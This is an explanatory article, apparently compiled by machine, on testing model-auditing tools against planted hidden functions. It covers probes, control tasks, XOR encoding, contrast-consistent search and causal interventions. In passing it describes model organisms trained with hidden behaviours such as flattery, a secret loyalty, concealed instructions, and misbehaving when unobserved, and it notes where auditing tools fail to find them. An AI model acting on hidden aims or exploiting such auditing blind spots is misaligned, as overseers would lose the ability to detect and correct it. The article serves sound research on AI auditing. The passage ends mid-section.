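# Planted hidden functions as ground truth for testing tools that audit what a model has learned

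## What it means to plant a hidden function, and what the test is meant to show

A planted hidden function is a rule, label or behaviour that researchers build into a machine-learning model, or into its data, so that they know in advance what a correct description of the model must contain. Researchers use planted functions mainly to test auditing tools. An auditing tool is a method, or an automated investigator that can use several methods, for reporting which concepts or behaviours a model has learned. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) audit models before releasing them. The result may be a claim that the model has a hidden aim, or that it has none, and someone then has to decide how far to trust that claim.

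Training adjusts a neural network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training examples, but it doesn't produce a list of the concepts the network has learned. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, wrote that audit tools are hard to test because we do not know which parts of an input actually matter to a model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the images come from a specialised cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner, so the network may learn to use the stamp. An engineer who suspects this can compare the network's outputs with and without the stamp, but one who doesn't suspect it needs a tool to find it, and has no known answer to check the tool's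 result against.

Planting a hidden function gives testers a known answer to check an auditing tool against, but only for a function that somebody invented. Auditors usually want to find a natural hidden objective, which is an aim or decision rule that a model acquires in ordinary training without anyone intending it, and that its outputs do not plainly show. It is an open question how far a tool's success at finding planted functions predicts its success at finding natural objectives.

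### What a tool can look at

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry the information that later layers use. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from these activations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the simplest kind, which fits a flat boundary between the activations for inputs that show the concept and the activations for inputs that do not.

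Some auditing tools don't need access to the model's weights or activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) call a method black-box if it only chooses the input text and samples what the model writes next. This includes asking ordinary questions, as well as writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. White-box methods also use the weights or activations.

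Researchers usually plant a function in a language model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The base model is the model before fine-tuning.

### The set-up

Let x be an input and y(x) the ordinary correct output for it. Researchers construct a function h(x), which in the simplest case takes the value 0 or 1. They combine y(x) and h(x) into a new target t(x) and train a model f to produce it. If the planting works, f depends on h, so f treats two inputs differently when they call for the same ordinary output but differ in h. Comparison models learn y(x) alone. A tool T then receives a model and returns a verdict T(f), and the researchers score the tool by comparing its verdicts with what they know about h.

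Suppose a lender has real loan records, each with the decision that followed. Researchers create a rule that reverses the decision if the applicant rents and applied in the last week of the month. For these applicants, who make up 8% of the records, h(x) = 1 and t(x) is the opposite of y(x). For all other applicants, t(x) equals y(x). The researchers train 50 models on the altered decisions and 50 on the original ones, shuffle all 100, and give them to a tool that must classify each model by whether it follows the rule.

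| | Tool flags the model | Tool does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 models trained with the rule | 45 | 5 |
| 50 models trained without the rule | 5 | 45 |

Sensitivity is the share of models with the planted function that the tool flags, here 45/50 = 0.9. The false-alarm rate is the share of models without the function that it flags, here 5/50 = 0.1. Both figures are needed because a tool that flags every model has a sensitivity of 1. With 50 models in each group, both estimates are also fairly imprecise. The 95% intervals are about 0.79 to 0.96 for sensitivity and about 0.04 to 0.21 for the false-alarm rate.

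Nor do the two rates give the chance that a flagged model really has the function. Suppose that one model in a hundred had it. Among 10,000 models the tool would flag 90 of the 100 that do and 990 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. (A verdict of "nothing found" raises difficulties of its own, because the tool might have been unable to see the function in that particular model.)

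The loan tool is given the rule to look for, which makes its task easier than the many audits that are open-ended. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let an automated investigator question a model and make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a second language model judges whether any guess is right. Knowing what to look for makes a large difference. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained medical image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag. Several explanation methods picked up the tag when the user knew to test for it, but none did so conclusively when the user did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, reporting that the explanations do contain a significant amount of information about an unknown signal. These findings can both be true,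 because a tool's output may contain information that no one is able to use. Still, a tool's score at testing for a known rule should not be taken as a measure of how well it finds an unknown one.

### Three places where the function can enter

Researchers can give h to the probe alone. In the loan case, they would take a model that never saw the rule, label the records with h, and train a probe to predict those labels from the activations. The probe may well succeed, since rental status and date are in the input and may survive into the activations. But the model's decisions do not depend on h, so a tool that reports "detecting" h is wrong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this idea to check probes. They give every word in a vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes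 for African Languages* (2025) does the same with random part-of-speech tags, so that "walk" might count as an adverb throughout. The model would not be expected to have learned these pairings, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. When selectivity is low, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, one cannot tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else.

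The function can also come from the input text. A researcher could write the lending rule into the instructions at the start of the prompt, and a language model might follow it without any change to its weights. One of the models that Cywiński and colleagues built works partly like this. Fine-tuning taught it to follow instructions in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and not to reveal them, but each particular instruction comes with the prompt. Recovering that instruction shows that a tool can decode something the model is currently reading, but not that it can find something stored in the model's weights.

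In the loan example, the training targets introduce h, which changes the weights. *Pando* (2026) describes 720 language models, each fine-tuned to follow a random decision tree over ten input fields. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Models also acquire natural objectives through training, so any argument from planted functions to natural ones has to rely mainly on these experiments.

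### A rule in the data may not be a rule in the model

Altering the training targets does not guarantee that the model learns h. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": which features are responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, and which features influence the model's prediction, whether or not that influence is sensible. An auditing tool describes the model, so we can judge its accuracy only against the second.

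A model can score well without learning the planted rule. A loan model that had not learned the rule but reproduced every original decision would still match 92% of the altered ones. Even perfect training accuracy does not show that a model learned the whole rule. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, designed images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. Their network reached 100% training accuracy using the edge objects alone. A tool that highlighted only the edge would have described that network correctly but scored lower if graded against the design of the data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a similar mismatch between importance scores taken from the data generator and the trained model's decision boundary.

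Zhang and colleagues responded by setting the weights by hand, so they know what the network computes. But nobody would otherwise build a network like their main one, which counts coloured pixels.

Zhou and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way but changed the data so that high accuracy required using a planted feature. They kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then added a mark, such as a watermark, to images according to the new label. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 this is 50%, so a model that scores 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the watermark. In one experiment they trained 100 bird classifiers this way and evaluated the tools only on the 70% that scored above 95%. They also rechecked an older dataset of dogs and birds, whose makers had treated the background as the correct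 explanation of a model's predictions, and found that a model could do well using the animal alone.

A third approach is to measure the dependence after training. Adebayo and colleagues take untagged images that the model assigns to other classes, add the hospital tag, and measure the fraction that switch to the tagged class. They count a model as planted if this fraction is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. Similarly, the loan researchers could move a renter's application from the 10th of the month to the 28th and check whether the decision changes.

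With language models the check is usually behavioural, and some planted models fail it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, in the smaller versions built on the open model Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions fixed in advance. It had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the base model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the six that failed included those planted with flattery, self-promotion and the secret loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that all their models show the planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, but they used a less strict test on larger versions, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the six may also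 have failed because the prompts were poor triggers. Still, if an auditor doesn't find flattery in the small model, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak or absent there.

### The inference and its four premises

The argument that gives these tests their point runs as follows. If a tool finds planted functions, it would find natural hidden objectives, provided that:

1. the model really computes the planted function;
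2. the comparison models do not;
3. the score comes from the function, and not from marks left by planting it or from simply asking the model;
4. natural objectives are as visible to that tool as planted ones.

Suppose premise 1 fails in the loan example because 10 of the 50 planted models never learned the rule. A perfect tool would flag only the other 40 and get a sensitivity of 0.8, lower than the 0.9 of the example's tool. But that tool flagged 45 planted models, so it must have flagged at least five that never learned the rule.

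Premise 2 is easy to overlook because nobody planted a rule in the comparison models. But they learned from real loan records. If the lender's staff were already harsher on renters late in the month, some comparison models may have learned a version of the rule from those records, and a few of the five "false alarms" would be correct. Checking the comparison models with the same test as the planted ones, as Adebayo and colleagues do, addresses this problem only for the functions the researchers thought of.

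Premise 3 requires groups that differ in the function and in nothing else a tool could detect, which is hard to arrange. For one set of experiments, Kane and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same kinds of prompt. One model in each pair misbehaves when the prompt indicates that nobody reviews its answers, and the other always answers well. Even in this careful design, each planted model trained on about 7,200 examples and its control on about 3,600, so the pairs also differ in how much training they received. The method of planting also matters, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on conversations demonstrating it.

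A model may also reveal its hidden function when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often readily disclosed theirs before further training against doing so, which means an investigator with a white-box tool could have scored well without the tool contributing anything. *Pando* deliberately varies whether its models explain their rules truthfully. When they do, black-box prompting matches or outperforms every white-box method tested.

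Premise 4 is a claim about objectives that are not in the test, so even carefully built planted models cannot establish it. The loan rule is clearly defined, covers a known 8% of cases and was planted all at once. A natural objective may have none of these properties. Zhang and colleagues explain that in their own test, one failure is enough to refute the claim that a tool works on every model of a given class, while a pass does not prove it. Even a failure is limited evidence about natural objectives, because a tool that misses a planted rule could still find an objective that a model acquired over a much longer training run, if that objective left a stronger trace in the activations.

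## When a model encodes a concept and when it uses it

Saying that a model "has" a planted function can mean either that the function's value is readable from the model's activations or that the function affects what the model does. Some auditing tools test only whether the value is readable. Such a tool can correctly report a function in a model where nobody planted it, because models carry a good deal of information that never affects their outputs.

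### Two definitions

Let c(x) be the value of a concept for an input x, for example 1 if a loan applicant rents and 0 if not, and let a(x) be the activations at one layer. A reader is any function that predicts c(x) from a(x). The model encodes c at that layer, relative to a stated class of readers, if some reader in the class predicts c(x) on new inputs with clearly higher accuracy than always choosing the more common value. The model uses c if changing only the value of c inside the model changes the output in the way expected for that concept. For the planted loan rule, switching h from 0 to 1 should turn approvals into refusals and vice versa.

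A model can encode a concept without using it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a credit score and the day of the month, and the next layer gives the day a weight of zero. Someone inspecting the first layer can recover the day perfectly, but overwriting it never changes the model's decision.

The opposite case depends on which readers we allow. The planted loan rule applies when the applicant rents (r) and applied in the last week of the month (m). A variant could instead reverse the decision when exactly one of these is true, which is an "exclusive or" (XOR).

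| Rents (r) | Last week (m) | r AND m | r XOR m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear reader computes a score w₁r + w₂m + b and outputs 1 if the score is positive. With the score r + m − 1.5, it reads AND correctly. For XOR, the second and third rows require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The first and last rows require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so a linear reader gets at most three of the four rows right.

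Suppose a layer holds only r and m, and later layers compute their XOR and reverse the decision accordingly. Changing r at that layer reverses the decision, so the model uses the XOR. But no linear reader can recover the XOR from that layer, although a reader with a small hidden layer could.

Real language models also contain features that do not lie along a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction, from a weak claim, that they represent some features this way. Days of the week are a counterexample to the strong claim, because language models arrange them in a circle. Researchers have predictably changed a model's answers by moving its activations around such a circle, so the model does use the circle. This is a milder case than XOR, because several flat boundaries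 can separate seven points on a circle.

### How much the reader may do for itself

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises the case for using linear probes, which is that they have less capacity to learn a property themselves, so their success is more likely to reflect something explicit in the activations. A nonlinear probe may memorise its training set, but it may also find real information that a linear probe misses, and that could justify using one with proper controls.

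Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount that knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy is never smaller than it. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

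Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove an awkward consequence of this definition. If every sentence produces different activations, a reader can in principle reconstruct the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence does. With no limit on the reader, a loan model that keeps its inputs distinguishable therefore "encodes" every rule that can be computed from an application.

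In practice, even powerful probes fall short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed representation. For English parts of speech, 0.23 of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. For Turkish, 0.13 bits more remained with BERT than with fastText. The true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT, because its activations also determine which word they came from. The researchers attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the mapping from limited data.

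Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they offer no measure of ease. The number of layers in the probe is not an adequate measure, because a probe with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough. In an audit, "the model encodes the rule" therefore means little until the auditor states the type of probe, its size and how much data it was trained on.

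### What control tasks measure

Control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, were meant to show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (difference) |
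|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on real tags is too similar across these probes to choose between them. The large probe does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and greatly reduces memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorises a lot, with 71.2% accuracy on random tags.

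Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because each word keeps one label and the labels are random. Keeping one label per word removes ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. Because the labels are random, a probe also has no pattern to generalise. The ideal solution is a look-up table with no trained parameters, which returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

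A further problem appeared when researchers changed the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared ordinary probes with a method that turns the probing task into a question for the language model GPT-2. The researchers trained a sequence of vectors to put before the question and left GPT-2 unchanged. They then repeated the tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe's own learning, it should have stayed about the same.

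| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, randomised GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 |

It fell for all three. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.80 compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. Yet on the randomised model, prompting learned almost nothing about real parts of speech. It scored 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. Control accuracy evidently also depends on how easily a method can identify individual words from the activations.

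Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity is harder to read in the second layer. Their linear probe also reached 96.3% on a baseline whose context-processing layers had never been trained. Control tasks remain useful for catching a probe that can memorise anything. But if planting a function made word identity harder to read, selectivity could rise without the model encoding the function any better, so auditors should be careful when comparing selectivity between a planted model and a clean one.

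### A planted letter that the task did not need

A selective probe can still find a concept that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by planting a property in artificial data. Their networks received two strings of up to 30 letters, all a or b, and had to say whether both began with the same letter. To plant the property, the researchers inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter of some strings, using a different scheme in each of four datasets.

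| Dataset | Strings that received a c | What c reveals about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | Nothing |
| Uncorrelated | First strings beginning with a | Nothing by itself |
| Partial | All strings beginning with a | If both strings contain c, the answer is "yes" |
| Full | Both strings whenever the answer is "yes" | The whole answer |

They trained a network on 20,000 examples from each dataset and then trained a probe to tell from its activations whether a string contained c. The probe performed well above chance on all four datasets, including the noise dataset, where c could not help with the task.

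The noise dataset is the least ambiguous of the four. In the uncorrelated dataset, c marks every first string that begins with a, so a network could in principle look for c instead of checking the first letter. We also don't know whether the network relied on c, the first letters or both in the full dataset. The probe finds c whether the letter is useless or reveals the answer, so its success doesn't show whether the model needs c.

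Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the network's hidden layer from 10 to 600 units. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but probes recovered c from them less accurately, which suggests that spare capacity makes this kind of incidental encoding more likely. Using a larger probe did not consistently improve recovery.

They found the same thing with real sentences. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in one version the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. In one type of network, a probe could still distinguish past from present with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word representations, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text.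 With random initial representations, the figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and nearly equal.

The tense result is more worrying for tests with planted functions, because researchers usually make both the planted and comparison models by fine-tuning the same base model. The comparison models are therefore likely to encode whatever the base model already encodes.

### Do language models encode every combination of features?

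A model might encode more than the separate facts in its input. If a layer linearly encodes two features, r and m, a linear reader can usually get r AND m from them, but it can't get r XOR m unless the layer encodes something more. A surprising claim about language models is that they linearly encode the XOR of any two features they linearly encode, even if the combination has no evident purpose.

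An AI safety researcher who expected this to be false tested it on Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The inputs were true and false statements about where cities are, with and without the word "not". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" is 1 for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones, and the model has little need for this category. The researcher took the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

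The probes classified the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly. They still did so after the researcher shifted the activations so that negated and plain statements had the same average, which stops a linear probe from detecting "not" itself. The result also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

With the model's weights shuffled, probes could still read whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". But they read the XOR of the two with at most 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can reach using only the separate features. The XOR's readability in the normal model therefore seems to depend on training. Someone else ran a similar test with a different model and product reviews, and reported more than 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for their XOR. That result is preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume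 that XORs are generally readable.

Researchers have offered several explanations. One is that the model computes many combinations early because later layers may need some of them. This is plausible for XORs with "not", since negation reverses a statement's truth, but less plausible for the XOR of "true" and "banana". Another is that the features interfere with each other. If some of the same components compute both, the model will represent one slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference.

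The explanation that the original tester found most likely, though not entirely satisfying, relies on a simple identity:

r XOR m = r + m − 2(r AND m)

If the activations have a separate direction for r AND m, a linear reader can combine it with r and m to get r XOR m. Many features that each correlate weakly with r AND m could together provide the same signal, so the model need not have a single direction for it.

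Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Newgas trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 on/off inputs, with three inputs on at a time. For any pair v₁ and v₂, the hidden units fall into four groups, according to whether each input raises or lowers their activation. Ignoring noise from the other inputs, typical activations are:

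| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network's output layer computes AND as 4(A + C − B1 − B2). As Newgas points out, different weights on the same four groups will produce any other truth table. For example, XOR is 6.67(B1 + B2 − 2C), up to rounding. Nobody trained the network to compute XOR, and its output layer never does, but a linear probe could read XOR from those groups.

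The weights also suggest why XORs may be less of a problem than feared. Reading XOR from these groups takes weights of 6.67, 6.67 and −13.33, while reading v₁ alone takes 4, 2.67, −4 and −2.67. Training that penalises large weights will therefore tend to produce a probe that reads v₁ rather than the XOR. Something similar seems to hold in Llama-2-13B, whose activations varied much more along the directions for "Alice" and "not" than along the direction for their XOR.

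Without such a difference, probes would transfer very badly. Suppose every training example has m = 0. Then r and r XOR m are identical, and a probe may learn their sum. On new examples with m = 1, the sum is 1 whether r is 1 (1 + 0) or 0 (0 + 1), so the probe can't distinguish the two cases. In practice, a probe for true statements trained on "Alice:" examples worked well on "Bob:" examples, though transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

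### What this means for a clean comparison model

The second premise of the argument from planted functions is that the comparison models do not compute the planted function. If "compute" means "encode", there is little reason to believe this. The loan rule is r (rental status) AND m (the last week of the month), and any comparison model that linearly encodes both will probably encode the rule too. A tool that flags every model in which a linear probe recovers the rule could flag all 50 planted models and all 50 clean ones. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate would then both be 1, even though it correctly identified every model as encoding the rule. A stranger rule might not help, because models may happen to encode even an arbitrary XOR.

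Researchers therefore have to check the clean models instead of labelling them "no" by default. If the tool claims to detect encoding, they can train the same probe, with the same amount of data, on the planted models, the comparison models and the base model. What matters then is how much better the probe does on the planted ones. If the tool claims to detect use, they have to test whether the rule affects each model's decisions, and a clean model that encodes the rule without using it is a proper negative case. (A probe may also have found a different concept that merely goes together with the planted one, which is a separate source of false detections.)

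### Why "uses" needs an intervention

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between encoding a concept and using it in terms of causal inference. It borrows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at the next.

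Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations h, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both h and the refusal, so h could predict refusals without causing them. To test whether h affects refusals, researchers have to replace it with other activations h̃, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare the refusal rate with the normal one. In the notation of causal inference, they compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where y is the output and "do" marks a value that the researchers have set. Determining what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt is harder, because it requires assumptions about what stays fixed.

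In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They think "encodes", among other words, can be read as a causal claim. The figure depends on how they matched ordinary verbs to Pearl's levels of causation. They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology and do not call the findings themselves unreliable.

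Replacing some of a model's activations may change its output even though the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour, so a successful intervention doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Researchers can also add a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, but that direction may mix several concepts or produce its effect in a way the model normally wouldn't.

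Planted functions make this last problem easier to catch, because researchers know exactly what a correct intervention should do. Suppose they edit the activations of a loan model and many approvals turn into refusals. They may have switched on the planted rule or only made the applicants look less creditworthy. If they switched on the rule, refusals should also turn into approvals, which lowering apparent creditworthiness should not cause.

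## False detections: tools that find a different concept

A tool may correctly detect that a model encodes something but misidentify what it is. Suppose a loan model has a planted rule for applicants who rent and apply late in the month, and a probe on the model's activations predicts well above chance whether the rule applies. If these applicants tend to be young, the probe may be detecting age instead of the rule. Researchers can test for this kind of error by planting a distractor, a second feature that the tool is not supposed to report, and checking whether the tool reports it under the target's name.

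### A search for knowledge without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe to find what a language model knows, without using any correct answers. This could be useful because people may not know the answers, or may want to see where a model's information differs from their own beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested whether CCS finds knowledge or something else. The method has four steps:

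1. Researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. They run both texts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They subtract the average of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and divide by the standard deviation. This is meant to remove the obvious difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".
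4. They train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

For each pair, training minimises this loss:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The trained probe sorts questions into two groups but doesn't show which group is "yes", so researchers choose the labeling that is right more than half the time.

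CCS relies on few features other than truth satisfying these conditions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that every yes/no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let h be any such feature, with the value 0 or 1, and let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then h − h = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. For example, the loss is zero if h is whether a question has an even number of letters. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express such a feature or that training would find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

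### "Banana" or "Shed"

The main experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each review appeared in two prompts, one with a sentence saying that its sentiment was "positive" and one saying "negative", which together formed a contrast pair. The researchers then gave a random half of the reviews a hidden bit of 0 and the other half a 1. They added "Banana" to the end of both prompts if the bit was 0 and "Shed" if it was 1, so the word carried no information about the review.

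They compared CCS with two simpler methods that also use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most and splits the reviews at zero. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters. Without the added words, all three methods classified sentiment with high accuracy. With the words, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on true sentiment | Accuracy on planted word |
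|---|---|---|
| CCS | About 50% (chance) | Two groups of runs, one of them at 100% |
| PCA | About 50% (chance) | High |
| K-means | About 50% (chance) | High |

Sentiment was still present in the activations, because a probe trained with the correct labels could detect it. The methods that did not use labels had found the more prominent feature instead.

The researchers trained the CCS probe 50 times on the same data, changing only its random initial weights. Many runs identified the planted word perfectly, and others did not. This is likely because the loss has several local minima, and training settles into one that is easy to reach from the initial weights. PCA has no initial weights to vary. Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss, but that doesn't prevent false detections if a "Banana" probe reaches as low a loss as a truth probe would.

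It may seem odd that these methods can find the word at all. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel out when they are compared. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation based on features that combine the word with the label, such as the XOR features that some language models seem to encode. Suppose that, along one direction, "positive" and "negative" lie further apart in prompts that end in "Banana". CCS subtracts the average of each column, which here is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative":

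| Added word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | "Positive" after subtraction | "Negative" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

After the subtraction, the two texts in every pair have opposite signs, which the loss rewards, but the sign of the "positive" text depends only on the added word.

The effect varied by task and model. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was less affected.

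Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distractor, in which a character called Alice gives a random opinion of each review. The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The researchers still don't claim to know exactly what the probes found. A probe that detected only whether Alice's opinion matched the final label would give the same results.

### What Cluster-Norm repairs

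Laurito and colleagues change the subtraction step. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and then normalise each cluster separately. In the table above, the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs would form two clusters. Subtracting each cluster's own averages turns all four values into 0, so the probe can no longer use the word. Nobody has to specify the words in advance. Averaging each pair is meant to hide the difference between true and false texts, so that the clusters do not separate by truth.

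They repeated the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, a model about a tenth the size of Chinchilla, and measured accuracy on the true sentiment:

| Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |

This is a large improvement, though a probe trained with the correct labels reached 0.94. When Alice's opinion was the distractor, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.56 to 0.77, but that of PCA only from 0.68 to 0.69.

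With Cluster-Norm, the result still depends on how the prompt is worded. On a set of true and false claims, CCS with Cluster-Norm scored 0.65 with a plain prompt and 0.74 when the prompt included instructions to read the claim literally and avoid common myths. Presenting the same instructions as ones given to a "Professor Smith" raised the score to 0.76. Removing Cluster-Norm barely changed these scores. If the probe detected what the model has learned about the claims, these changes in wording shouldn't affect its score.

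A related problem is that a model may represent both what it would itself treat as true and what some character believes. A character's beliefs can also be consistent, with probabilities that add up to 1, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that more consistency conditions will not solve the problem. Laurito and colleagues agree that their own method doesn't solve it either.

The evidence on less obvious opinions conflicts. In one experiment's prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched Alice's expected answers for companies. On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found no probe that did, and they think the smaller model represents this opinion less clearly.

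Cluster-Norm also works only if the distractor varies independently of the target. If every positive review ended in "Banana" and every negative one in "Shed", each cluster would contain only one sentiment, and normalising within clusters would remove the sentiment along with the word.

### Turning up the correlation

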